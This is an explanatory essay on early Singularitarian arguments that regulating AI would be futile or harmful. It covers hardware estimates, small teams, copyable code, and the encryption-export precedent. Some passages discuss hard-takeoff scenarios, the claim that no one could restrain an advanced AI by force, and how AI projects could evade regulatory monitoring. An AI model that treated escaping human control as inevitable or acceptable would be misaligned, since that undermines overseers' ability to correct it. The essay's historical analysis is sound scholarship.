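# Early Singularitarian Arguments That AI Regulation Would Be Futile or Harmful

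## Who argued against AI regulation, and the shape of the argument

Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence and work to bring that about or to make it go well. Between about 2000 and 2015, many of them argued that governments could not control AI development and would do damage by trying. They also believed that AI could be harmful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued against regulation at length in 2001, opposed it because he thought it would make human extinction from badly built AI more likely.

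Early Singularitarians argued that regulation would not stop dangerous AI (the futility claim) and that it would make the outcome worse (the harm claim). They often asserted both together, but the two claims need different support. A law would be futile but do little harm if nobody obeyed it, and it could do a great deal of harm if only careful people did.

### The circle around the Singularity Institute

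The argument developed on email lists. In the 1990s the Extropy Institute ran one for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to take humans beyond their biological limits. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a browsable copy of the archive, names among the list's members the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. In March 1999 Yudkowsky started a separate list for people who wanted to work on the Singularity, the point at which minds greater than human ones set the pace of events. The announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, ruled out futuristic debate. It gave the common aim as reaching the Singularity "as fast as possible", which is relevant to the same people's arguments against delay.

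Much of the later dispute over regulation took place on another list, SL4, short for "shock level 4" on a scale Yudkowsky devised. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained that the scale measured what a person could consider calmly, and that someone at level two could think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair".

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dates from July 2000. A note in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky's earlier roadmap, gives that date and adds that the institute's creation had made much of the plan obsolete. Yudkowsky was its research fellow. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and then chief technology officer of the company Webmind, belonged to the same circle and argued on SL4, though he did not share all of SIAI's views.

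Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is one of three terms that recur in these people's writing. It means a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, unlike a program that only plays chess. Goertzel co-edited a book titled *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2007.

Friendly AI was SIAI's name for an AI whose goals stay good for humans as it improves itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined it as an AI that helps humans and does not harm them, however far it advances once it can make plans in the real world. He ruled out any design that depends on the AI being stupid or misinformed, since it would fail once the AI grew cleverer. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could hold an AI back by force.

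A hard takeoff is a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, driven by the AI improving itself. In a soft takeoff, the same rise happens gradually. Goertzel thought much of the disagreement about regulation came from this difference. *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes him as saying that regulation and careful peer review are potentially relevant if the rise is gradual, but that a hard takeoff does not offer the same chances to put safeguards in place. He guessed that the takeoff would be "semi-hard", which he did not find reassuring.

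### Vinge's prediction and Joy's proposal

The futility claim is older than SIAI. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but allowed that superhuman intelligence might never arrive. If single neurons did far more computing than most researchers supposed, the machines of 1992 might fall short of a brain by a factor of ten billion, and hardware progress might level off before closing the gap.

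Vinge thought that the Singularity, if possible, would come even if every government in the world understood and feared the threat. He argued that advances in automation bring such compelling economic, military or artistic advantages that outlawing them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Vinge's argument is about rivalry and does not depend on AI being cheap, so it would apply equally to two superpowers with enormous laboratories. But a ban lets someone else develop AI first only if it fails to bind every serious competitor. Vinge asserted that even universal fear among governments would not stop development. His reason, competitive advantage, explains why an agreement would be under strain, but it does not show that every agreement must break.

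He used the same reasoning against safety rules built into the machine. Rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous models. He thought people could still influence the starting conditions and nudge events in a better direction, though it might not be clear which nudge was right.

Seven years later Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. In *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper account from that autumn, Dixon (2000) summarised Joy's warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Joy proposed relinquishment, which means deciding not to develop a dangerous technology at all.

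Joy and Kurzweil, one of his critics, both believed that destructive power was coming within reach of small groups. In *Promise and Peril*, a reply to Joy's article, Kurzweil (2000) reported Joy's fear that college laboratories would soon be able to make designer pathogens, and said that he often found himself defending Joy against people who thought such things impossible. Joy wanted to stop the research before small groups gained that power, but Kurzweil replied that abandoning whole fields would drive them underground, into the hands of less responsible people.

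Kurzweil, however, opposed broad bans but accepted some controls. He accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline under which nanotechnologists would forgo building anything able to copy itself in the natural environment. He also said that protection would need to include oversight by regulatory bodies.

### Three policies, two minuses and a plus

Yudkowsky's answer to Joy went further. *Creating Friendly AI* compares three policies in its closing part and marks each one's heading with a plus or minus sign: regulation (−), relinquishment (−) and selective support (+).

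He began by arguing that nobody can choose a future without risk, so the task is to find the smallest one. People who cannot accept any risk of extinction, he wrote, may prefer a 95% chance of a 90% risk, with a supposed 5% chance of no risk, to a guaranteed 20% risk. The first option carries an 85.5% chance of disaster overall, compared with 20% for the second. The figures are invented to illustrate the mistake and do not show that restricting AI is the 85.5% option. He has to make that case in the rest of the chapter.

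Yudkowsky used "regulation" to mean compulsory design features or a review board with power over projects. He rated it negatively because he expected legislators to choose rules that sounded safe but were not. He discussed controlling computer hardware only under relinquishment, and only as a worldwide halt to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of chip power. He dismissed that as less plausible than persuading the world to give up nuclear weapons. His comparison left out any option between rules about software and a worldwide halt to chip progress.

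Yudkowsky argued against relinquishment on the grounds that opponents of cloning or genetically modified food can succeed by keeping the technology rare, while a ban on AI or nanotechnology works only if it stops every party forever. He called these technologies "catalytic" because a single success by anyone changes everything. Joy had written that "we" must give them up. Yudkowsky objected that no such "we" existed, and that if it did, it could more easily end world hunger. He thought the most that could be achieved was an official policy against AI in the United States and most other countries.

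Selective support means choosing the technology one prefers and speeding it up. Each extra supporter helps a little, whereas a law does nothing until its backers have enough political power to pass it. Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI to come before mature nanotechnology because he thought a safe AI would help more with the dangers of nanotechnology than safe nanotechnology would help with the dangers of AI. The policy also matched SIAI's own programme, and the recommendations name support for the institute as one way to carry it out. Yudkowsky therefore had a stake in the result of the comparison, though that does not make his reasoning wrong.

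### Four premises

The case against regulation in these and other singularitarian writings up to about 2015 rests on four premises. Each supports both the claim that regulation would be futile and the claim that it would be harmful.

1. Small teams would need only cheap hardware. Yudkowsky reasoned that the more computing power researchers have, the less brilliant they need to be, until "any good hacker" might manage to build an AI. A government cannot watch everyone who owns a computer, so a ban would fail. The harm comes from the delay. Better chips make AI easier to build but do not obviously make it easier to build a Friendly one, so a law that slows research while chips keep improving leaves more people able to build AI, and less able people among them.

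2. Code cannot be contained. An AI is software, and anyone who has a copy can make another and hide it. The authorities could therefore never be sure of having removed a forbidden program. Controls would weigh mainly on those who work in the open, where colleagues can criticise a design and pass on what they know about safety. Yudkowsky expected a ban to take all AI projects out of public view. The first developer would then be more likely to be someone who had learned nothing from the others.

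3. Bans push research underground or abroad. The work continues wherever the law does not reach, which is Vinge's point. The harm is again a less careful first developer, because the people who obey a ban are on the whole the people who worry about consequences. Yudkowsky thought that outlawing AI would make it far more likely that the leading project belonged to a fringe group or a rogue state.

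4. Regulators are too slow or too ignorant. An AI able to do AI research might reach superintelligence before policy-makers could develop adequate safeguards, as Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, suggested. Rules passed in good time would fail too if obeying them did not make an AI safe. Here the harm is bad safety theory made law, binding even on researchers who know better. Yudkowsky's example was a requirement for "nonoverridable Asimov Laws", after the commands built into the robots of Isaac Asimov's fiction.

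Some of the premises depend on others. An outlaw project is a threat only if it can get the computing power it needs without attracting notice, so the fear of research going underground depends heavily on the belief in cheap hardware. So does part of the worry about copied code, since a stolen program is of little use without a machine to run it on. The complaint about regulators does not depend on cheap hardware, because a legislature could write a foolish rule even for a technology that only three companies can afford.

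The argument that delay is harmful also has a weakness, because it assumes that safety research would gain little from the extra years. Yet Yudkowsky expected his own theory of Friendliness to improve "with time and experience". If so, a pause that left safety researchers free to work would be worth something. He answered that a ban would cripple the academic spread of Friendly AI theory along with everything else. But that is a prediction about one kind of ban, and a law could in principle restrict building AI without restricting the theory.

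### Disagreement among singularitarians

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who posted on SL4, wanted AI to be regulated. In May 2003 he sent the list his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, in which he called SIAI's failure to see the importance of politics "a fundamental error" (Hibbard 2003). On his web page about the debate, *SIAI critique*, he accused his opponents of contempt for the democratic process.

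He too listed three policies, but divided them differently: prohibit AI, allow it without regulation, or allow it and regulate it. He assigned the unregulated option to SIAI and most members of SL4. Like them, he rejected prohibition, because he thought it technically impossible to prevent people from building outlaw AIs without stopping technological progress worldwide. He also noted that Joy himself was pessimistic about a ban because people would want the benefits. But he did not think this settled whether AI should be regulated. Without regulation, he argued, wealthy institutions would have motives to build unsafe systems, and one of those systems would probably be the seed of the Singularity.

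Much of the difference came from timing, as Goertzel had suspected. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, long enough for a frightened public to demand action and for governments to respond. He conceded that anyone who expected machine intelligence to rise too fast for governments to react had no reason to worry about regulation. He also agreed that regulating the research of 2003 would be counter-productive, because nothing yet approached real intelligence.

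SIAI's language softened over the decade. In 2001 Yudkowsky called relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility". In a 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote only that the benefits of AI and the competitive advantage it offers would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce. They also recommended funding research on methods for international cooperation on AI, in the hope of avoiding an arms race that the least careful competitor might win.

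## Cheap hardware and small teams

The belief that small teams could build AI on cheap hardware depends on computing power replacing human cleverness. In the usual picture of the Singularity, a rising curve of computing power crosses the fixed level of a human brain, and AI follows. Yudkowsky instead pictured a falling line that represents the intelligence researchers need to build an AI. In 2001 he put this line far above human level. Peaks below it represent the best AI projects of the day. More computing power lowers the line, and AI arrives when the line touches the highest peak.

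### The falling threshold

Yudkowsky wrote that if the United States and most other countries banned AI, Moore's Law would still bring AI within reach of nations that ignored the ban, then of factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement". Finally, somebody might create an AI by accident, which he thought might become possible with a single parallel computer a thousand times as powerful as a brain, or a global network a million times as powerful.

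He thought Friendliness depended on a good design and a deep understanding of the problem, so faster chips would not obviously help with it. He believed that in 2001 building an AI at all took more genius than making it Friendly. Anyone who could build one on a Pentium III, a home computer chip of the time, would be far cleverer than he was and would probably know more about Friendliness too. But once building an AI took much less genius than making it Friendly, people could build one without being able to make it safe.

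A large surplus of computing power would also make the safer projects lose the race. Programmers could then breed AIs by directed evolution, generating many programs and keeping the best, which would work as well as careful design. Most of the remaining effort would go into Friendliness, so a project that skipped it would finish first. Yudkowsky thought humanity might survive this with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred.

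He inferred the falling line because he thought cleverer builders would probably need less computing power. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had better evidence. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he described how programs that read printed text had changed as computers grew faster. At the end of the 1980s, when widely available machines ran about 10 million instructions a second, programmers built the detectors for parts of letters by hand. Once machines passed 100 million instructions a second, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best programs learned everything that way.

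Moravec's account of speech recognition suggests that some of the difficulty had shifted to collecting training data. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II program learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers, whom the researchers rewarded with pizza and ice cream. A hacker working alone would have lacked the volunteers as well as the hardware.

### When a chip would match a brain

Yudkowsky did not say how much computing power an AI would need, because he thought nobody knew. Moravec had estimated what it would take to match a brain. He started from the retina, since robot-vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

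1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Hans Moravec scaled up his estimate for the retina to get 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. He checked this against Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. He rated its computing power at one-thirtieth of the brain's, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess.

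Yudkowsky put a single chip of March 2001 at about 10⁹ operations a second, doubling "every couple of years or so". Neither man combined this figure with the estimate for the brain, about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. If one instruction counts as one operation, the chip falls short by a factor of 100,000, or about 16.6 doublings. A single chip would then match a brain in about 2026 if speed doubles every 18 months, or in about 2034 if it doubles every two years.

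The result is sensitive to both inputs. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. His estimate of the brain's capacity had also changed. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his retrospective on his own forecasts, puts his 1970s figure at about 10¹². Others thought 10¹⁴ was too low. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), the researcher Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat, highly specialised tissue, while the cortex is a dense network that may compute much more. He counted signals between groups of cortical cells and got 10¹⁶. Moravec answered that such counts are a poor guide to useful computation, because the same amount of switching can produce very different amounts of it.

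| Estimate of the brain, operations per second | Doublings needed from 10⁹ | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² (Moravec, 1970s) | 10.0 | 2011 | 2016 | 2021 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec, 1998) | 16.6 | 2017 | 2026 | 2034 |
| 10¹⁶ (Sandberg, 1998) | 23.3 | 2024 | 2036 | 2047 |

These dates are for one chip, and a well-funded group could have reached the same speed earlier by connecting many chips. Moravec noted in 1998 that supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars were already within a factor of a hundred of his figure, and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. He did not expect anybody to use them for AI, because he saw no sense in tying up a rare twenty-million-dollar machine to make one artificial human when millions of real humans were available. He thought machines with human-like performance would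 make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. The belief that AI would arrive on cheap hardware therefore depended partly on the assumption that nobody would pay for expensive hardware first. AI companies later proved that assumption wrong.

Yudkowsky thought that creating AI by accident might become possible once networked computing power matched a million human brains, or 10²⁰ operations a second on Moravec's figure. He guessed that a billion computers might be connected to the Internet, though he admitted that nobody knew. At 10⁹ operations a second each, they would total 10¹⁸, which is fewer than seven doublings below the threshold. He thought the world's networked computing power was doubling at least every nine months, so on those numbers the network would have passed the threshold in about 2006. The absence of an accident does not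 refute him, since he said only that one might become possible, but it suggests that the world's total processing power is a poor guide to what anybody can build with it.

If the resources needed to build AI only ever fall, every ban eventually fails, so the argument against a ban does not depend on predicting when. Yudkowsky later made a joke of this idea, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. The joke gives no starting IQ, so nobody can use it to calculate how long a ban would last, and it treats danger as a matter of intelligence alone, without considering money.

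### Whether a small team could do it

Moravec's estimates did much to make brain-like machines seem affordable, but he doubted that a handful of people could build one. In the 1998 commentary, Robin Hanson had asked him why, if faster computers drive AI, we shouldn't give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest.

Moravec answered with a simple model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, human-level AI needs 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20. If the funder keeps only the best ten and gives each a supercomputer costing $10 million a year, the hardware is ready in year 14, but the ten still have to make all the discoveries. Moravec wrote that many contributions depend on luck and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets",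 and he did not think ten researchers could do enough trial and error in the time.

He had already conceded that if somebody gave a few researchers 100 trillion operations a second overnight, other bottlenecks would appear. 100 trillion was his figure for a brain, so a lone hacker who bought a brain-equivalent computer would be in much the same position.

Hanson also doubted that hardware was the main constraint. Progress had followed computer speed in fields such as chess and speech recognition, but many researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need so much computing. They had chosen problems where the obstacle seemed to be how much their programs knew. If they were right about that obstacle, faster chips would lower the threshold less than Yudkowsky supposed.

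By 2010 SIAI itself put less weight on hardware. Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem, which would need new insight and which Moore's Law alone would not solve. This is in tension with the 2001 argument that very fast chips would let a lone hacker succeed without much insight. But it still favours small teams, because a few people can have an important idea without a large budget. It also makes the regulator's task look harder, since inspectors can't count ideas the way they count machines.

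In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued online about, among other things, how many ideas were needed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts; "foom" is their word for very fast self-improvement. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to spend millions on tools that help improve one another. It would keep the improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

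Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and then led a team that tried it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had the right technology and a long head start, but the team's tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a big community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds, or a single one, would be an exception.

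Yudkowsky replied that the difference lay in how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work, and how much each gain makes the next one easier. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. An AI that rewrites its own program improves its ability to make further improvements, whereas Engelbart's team still had to think with the brains they started with. Hanson was not persuaded that AIs would gain more from past successes than human teams with good tools do.

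Engelbart's failure is a single case, and he never had a machine that could do research, so it cannot show what such a machine would do. It is better evidence about the earlier stage, when people still do the research. If Hanson is right about that stage, secrecy would seriously hurt a team hiding from the law by cutting it off from the community that supplies the small insights, which cheap hardware would not replace. Yudkowsky's outlaw team is plausible only if a few large insights are enough to produce an AI that can find the rest itself.

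### How a ban could make AI more dangerous

The first argument that regulation would be harmful rests on the falling cost of computing. If a ban slowed AI research while chips kept improving, as Yudkowsky expected, computing power not yet used for AI would accumulate, which later writers call a hardware overhang. After a ten-year ban, the same money would buy about 100 times as much computing if chips doubled every 18 months, or 32 times as much if they doubled every two years. Anyone who broke the ban, or began work when it ended, would have that advantage.

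Yudkowsky feared that abundant hardware would let less able groups build an AI. He also expected it to speed up a hard takeoff, and thought it might allow a less intelligent AI to start one. He concluded that the best time to create a Friendly AI was soon after computers first became powerful enough for AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues added in 2010 that if AI software lagged behind hardware, there might be a "glut of hardware" on which to run many copies of an AI at high speed. They were describing a lag that could occur without a ban, because software was harder to develop than hardware, and a ban would lengthen it.

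The argument depends on chip progress being independent of AI research, which was a fair assumption at the time. Moravec told Hanson that AI projects had never had enough money for a supercomputer. Most of the few supercomputers that existed were used to design nuclear weapons at the national laboratories or break codes at the National Security Agency. Chip-makers would have lost little business if AI researchers had stopped buying. The assumption would become much weaker if AI became one of the main reasons for making better chips, because an AI ban would then also reduce the money for chips.

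Hanson saw the same effect in 1998 but viewed it favorably. He wrote that if adding workers never made each of them less productive, the best plan would be to stop AI research immediately and hire millions of researchers once the hardware became cheap enough. Waiting makes sense for someone who only wants AI at the lowest cost. Yudkowsky feared such an influx of newcomers with powerful machines. The overhang therefore does harm only if the people who use it are less careful than those who would have built AI earlier, or if the change happens too fast to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky believed both, though Moore's Law doesn't imply either one.

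### The largest computers

In May 2003 Hibbard agreed that individual researchers would make the breakthroughs, but he did not expect them to keep control of the results. He thought wealthy organisations would read the published work, hire the researchers or buy the results, and that governments might seize the research, as he said they had done with cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would then run on these organisations' "$5,000,000,000 computers" rather than the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks. He thought the dangerous AIs would be those able to form close personal relations with huge numbers of people.

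Hibbard's two prices differ by a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings. If a dollar buys the same amount of computing in both machines, a desktop will take 30 years to match the large machine if computing power doubles every 18 months, or 40 years if it doubles every two years. Large machines lose some of this advantage because their parts are difficult to connect. In 1992, Moravec could get only about 40 million instructions a second out of a 4,096-processor machine for his robot program, twice the speed of the computer on his desk. Even so, an organisation willing to spend billions should reach any given threshold long before a hobbyist does.

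In his reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, though for a different reason. Hibbard worried that companies would build AIs to serve profit and governments to serve political and military power. Yudkowsky did not believe that people with such aims understood enough to control what they made. He feared that with "truly insane amounts of computing power" they could brute-force an AI, getting it to work without knowing how it did so. Because they could not brute-force Friendliness, they might then destroy the world by accident.

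He was applying the 2001 argument to money instead of time. More computing power lets less knowledgeable people succeed, whether they wait for it or pay for it. The difference matters for regulation because people who wait for cheap chips are numerous and hard to find, while buyers of five-billion-dollar computers are few and conspicuous. Yudkowsky did not address this in his reply, and Hibbard's proposals were for regulating AI development, not specifically the machines.

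Yudkowsky's view of relinquishment would not have changed if hobbyists had been able to build AI only decades after rich organisations, because hobbyists would still have been able to build it eventually. He also rejected the model of AI he found in Hibbard's critique, in which an AI's power is proportional to its computing resources and everybody's technology improves at roughly the same rate. In a hard takeoff, a better-designed AI could beat one with more hardware. Still, a law that has to bind only a few rich organisations for thirty years is much easier to imagine than one that has to bind every computer owner from the start.

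### Running a mind and producing one

Opponents of regulation overlooked that the estimates of the brain's computing power left out learning. Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second is the speed at which a finished mind runs. A machine of that speed that learned as slowly as a person would take twenty years, or about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, to reach adulthood, and would carry out some 6 × 10²² operations in that time. To finish in one year, it would have to be twenty times as fast, even if its designers got everything right at the first attempt.

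In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec pointed out that each animal must learn for itself, while a robot can receive a copy of what another machine has learned. He imagined large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, working through the training examples and condensing the results into settings for ordinary machines. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so if a single chip reaches 10¹⁴ in 2026 or 2034, it would reach the factory's 10¹⁷ in 2041 or 2054, respectively.

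In the 1998 commentary he also estimated that evolution had needed no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including the failures, to produce natural intelligence. He took this to suggest that a feasible amount of engineering trial and error could produce AI too, since engineers had already repeated much of evolution's work. But he expected the trials to come from a growing robotics industry larger than the information industry of the day.

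In 2001, Yudkowsky asked how much computing power it takes to build an AI, but he pictured programmers doing most of the building by thinking. An AI designed by hand doesn't need expensive training, so anyone clever enough to write the program needs only a machine fast enough to run it. Directed evolution was the exception, and he expected it to seriously rival design only when computing power was far more than sufficient. The lone hacker in his argument needs either a design he can write himself or enough computing power to search for one, and having a computer as fast as a brain doesn't guarantee either.

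People kept estimating the cost of running a mind for years afterwards. In April 2015, Katja Grace, writing for the research project AI Impacts, still used Moravec's figure to estimate when brain-equivalent hardware would become affordable (Grace, 2015). This is a reasonable way to estimate when an AI could compete with a human worker on cost, but it does not show when a small team could make one. On Moravec's picture of the factory, a hobbyist could own a machine able to run a human-level AI 15 or 20 years before owning one able to train it, and until then would have to get a copy from somebody else.

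## Code that can be copied and hidden

Singularitarians thought a copy of an AI would be easy to get. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, but an AI needs no rare material, and its author can duplicate it at almost no cost. No authority can recall the copies, and work on an AI looks like ordinary programming. Since Yudkowsky thought a single success by anyone would change everything, one missed copy could defeat a ban.

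Ben Goertzel also compared AI with nuclear weapons a decade later. He and his colleague Joel Pitt were developing OpenCog, an AGI project whose code anyone could read and reuse. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) pointed out that countries can detect each other's nuclear tests from a distance, but would find it much harder to detect violations of an international ban on AI.

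Yudkowsky doubted that inspectors would learn much even from reading the code. He wrote that AI developers had often boasted of copying the brain's architecture when their programs could not compete with an earthworm. He compared rules about AI design to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which divides a program into self-contained parts. Under such a law, a programmer who did not understand modularity would write code that looked modular but probably wasn't. He was objecting to compulsory safety features, but the difficulty of telling what a program's design really is would also help anyone hiding a forbidden design inside an ordinary-looking program.

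### Telling narrow AI from AGI

Goertzel and Pitt thought that a government could not define which programs it was banning. They believed narrow AI, which does one kind of task such as searching the web or trading currencies, was fundamentally different from AGI. But they knew of no test that would reliably separate a narrow system from a "proto-AGI", meaning one that represents dramatic progress towards human-level intelligence. They asked how intelligent a search interface, a call-centre chatbot or a cleaning robot would have to be before the government banned it. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise such tests and reached no definite conclusion. OpenCog was hard to classify because its learning modules also worked as narrow AI.

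They gave examples of how people would evade a ban. If a government outlawed AI in trading systems, they asked, who would stop a hedge-fund programmer from replacing the approved statistical formula with better machine-learning code? If it limited the intelligence of video game characters, they said, hackers would release modifications with smarter ones.

They were most pessimistic about the period after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that would make human-level AGI look like a real prospect to politicians and the public. By then, they wrote, AGI's value would be too obvious for a ban to work, and monitoring its development would be "next to impossible". Part of their reason was that countries without a ban would continue developing it.

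Hibbard (2003) had already suggested a way around the problem of definition in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He proposed regulating any machine that learned and could perform more than a set number of operations per second. He guessed 10¹⁵, ten times Moravec's figure for the brain. Harmless programs that needed more could get an exemption, and inspectors would check how their owners used them. Officials would have to determine only whether a chatbot learned and how fast its computer was, not whether it was a proto-AGI. The hedge-fund programmer's machine would probably fall below the limit. Hibbard acknowledged that the plan would be in trouble if somebody achieved human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second, a ten-thousandth of his limit.

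He also doubted that a serious project could stay hidden, whatever its code looked like. An ambitious project needs many people, and some of them will take bribes or fall out and inform on the others. The hedge-fund programmer can hide a few lines of code because he needs nobody's help. Monitoring is close to impossible only if an AGI project can be nearly that small, so the argument about hidden code depends on the argument about small teams.

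### The fight over encryption exports

Encryption is the closest precedent from the period. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government restricted its export for decades and largely gave up in 2000. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) is a critical history of the policy. Whitfield Diffie had helped invent public-key cryptography, which protects Internet commerce. He and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, part of an industry that wanted looser rules.

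Officials first tried to control the ideas. After academics began publishing on cryptography in the 1970s, the government sought the power to treat such research as secret from the moment it was created, as the Department of Energy claimed to do with nuclear research. The National Security Agency hoped that a committee studying the question would recommend legal restraints, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers.

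Officials had more success restricting encryption products. The law classed encryption as a munition, so each foreign sale needed its own licence. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive to produce, so the export rules weakened encryption inside the United States too.

The government had trouble separating military encryption from civilian encryption, much as Goertzel and Pitt expected trouble with AGI. A system good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough to protect a top-secret message. Officials used key length to separate them instead. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key, so a 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as much work to break as a 40-bit key. Under a 1992 deal, products with 40-bit keys could get quick approval. A personal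 computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month.

Around the same time, the government had trouble with Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote it, was a programmer new to cryptography. A federal grand jury investigated for over a year and dropped the case without explanation. MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily read, and the government did not challenge its right to do so.

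In *Bernstein v. United States*, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, claimed a free-speech right to publish the code of a new encryption algorithm online without a licence. He won in a federal district court and again, in 1999, in the Ninth Circuit appeals court. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never happened. The government issued new rules and persuaded the court that the dispute was moot. The case never produced a final ruling that the government could not restrict the publication of code.

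Controlling cryptographic ideas as well as products would have required far more intrusive laws. When the British government proposed to extend export controls to intangibles, FIPR, an information policy think tank, warned that researchers would need a licence for every fax and email about cryptography they sent abroad. It added that people might get around the rule by publishing the material on a website first.

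The American rules of January 2000 largely abandoned key length as a test, and people who published open-source encryption only had to notify the government. Yet even Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, judged that for forty of its fifty years it had succeeded in its purpose, which was to prevent the wide use of encryption. In 2000, years after PGP appeared, encryption still protected only a tiny share of the world's communications. To work well, it had to be part of a product's design from the start, and most products came from companies that followed the rules.

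The policy collapsed for several reasons besides copying. Internet commerce needed encryption, European governments stopped following American policy, and the US government itself wanted to buy secure software off the shelf. Open-source programming made control even harder, because no single manufacturer was responsible for the software.

Neither Yudkowsky, in his 2001 case against regulation and relinquishment, nor Goertzel and Pitt used the precedent of cryptography. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that it was hard to find a developed economy that had slowed a vaguely defined and widely useful technology because of speculative risks, and they discussed nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Hibbard mentioned cryptography, but as evidence that governments could seize research. Diffie and Landau's history contradicts him about the 1970s, when the government failed to control cryptography research and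 then succeeded in limiting the use of cryptography.

Hibbard's limit on computing speed resembles the old limit on encryption key length, but exceeding it is more expensive. Customers saw no reason to accept 56-bit keys when 128-bit keys cost almost nothing extra, whereas a project that wants a thousand times more computing power has to find and pay for the machines.

### The published algorithm

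Yudkowsky and Goertzel thought of an AI mainly as a program, so anyone who copied the code would have the AI. AI companies now have both an algorithm, the method for training and running a model, and weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces. Many also sell access to a model that runs on computers they control, so customers receive only its answers.

Anyone who reads an algorithm can copy it, and nobody can reliably detect the copying. Hibbard accepted this even though he wanted regulation, telling Yudkowsky that important algorithms had "proved impossible to keep secret for any length of time". He thought that even if that changed, powerful organisations would obtain the algorithms essential to intelligence. But he also said that an AI's power would depend on its computing resources, which a copied algorithm does not supply.

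To turn an algorithm into a model, somebody has to train it. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI published estimates of training compute with *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026). They put Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. On a machine running at Hibbard's limit, that would take:

5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 5.8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 184 years

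Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper each year, but a hobbyist with a published algorithm and one computer is still far from having such a model.

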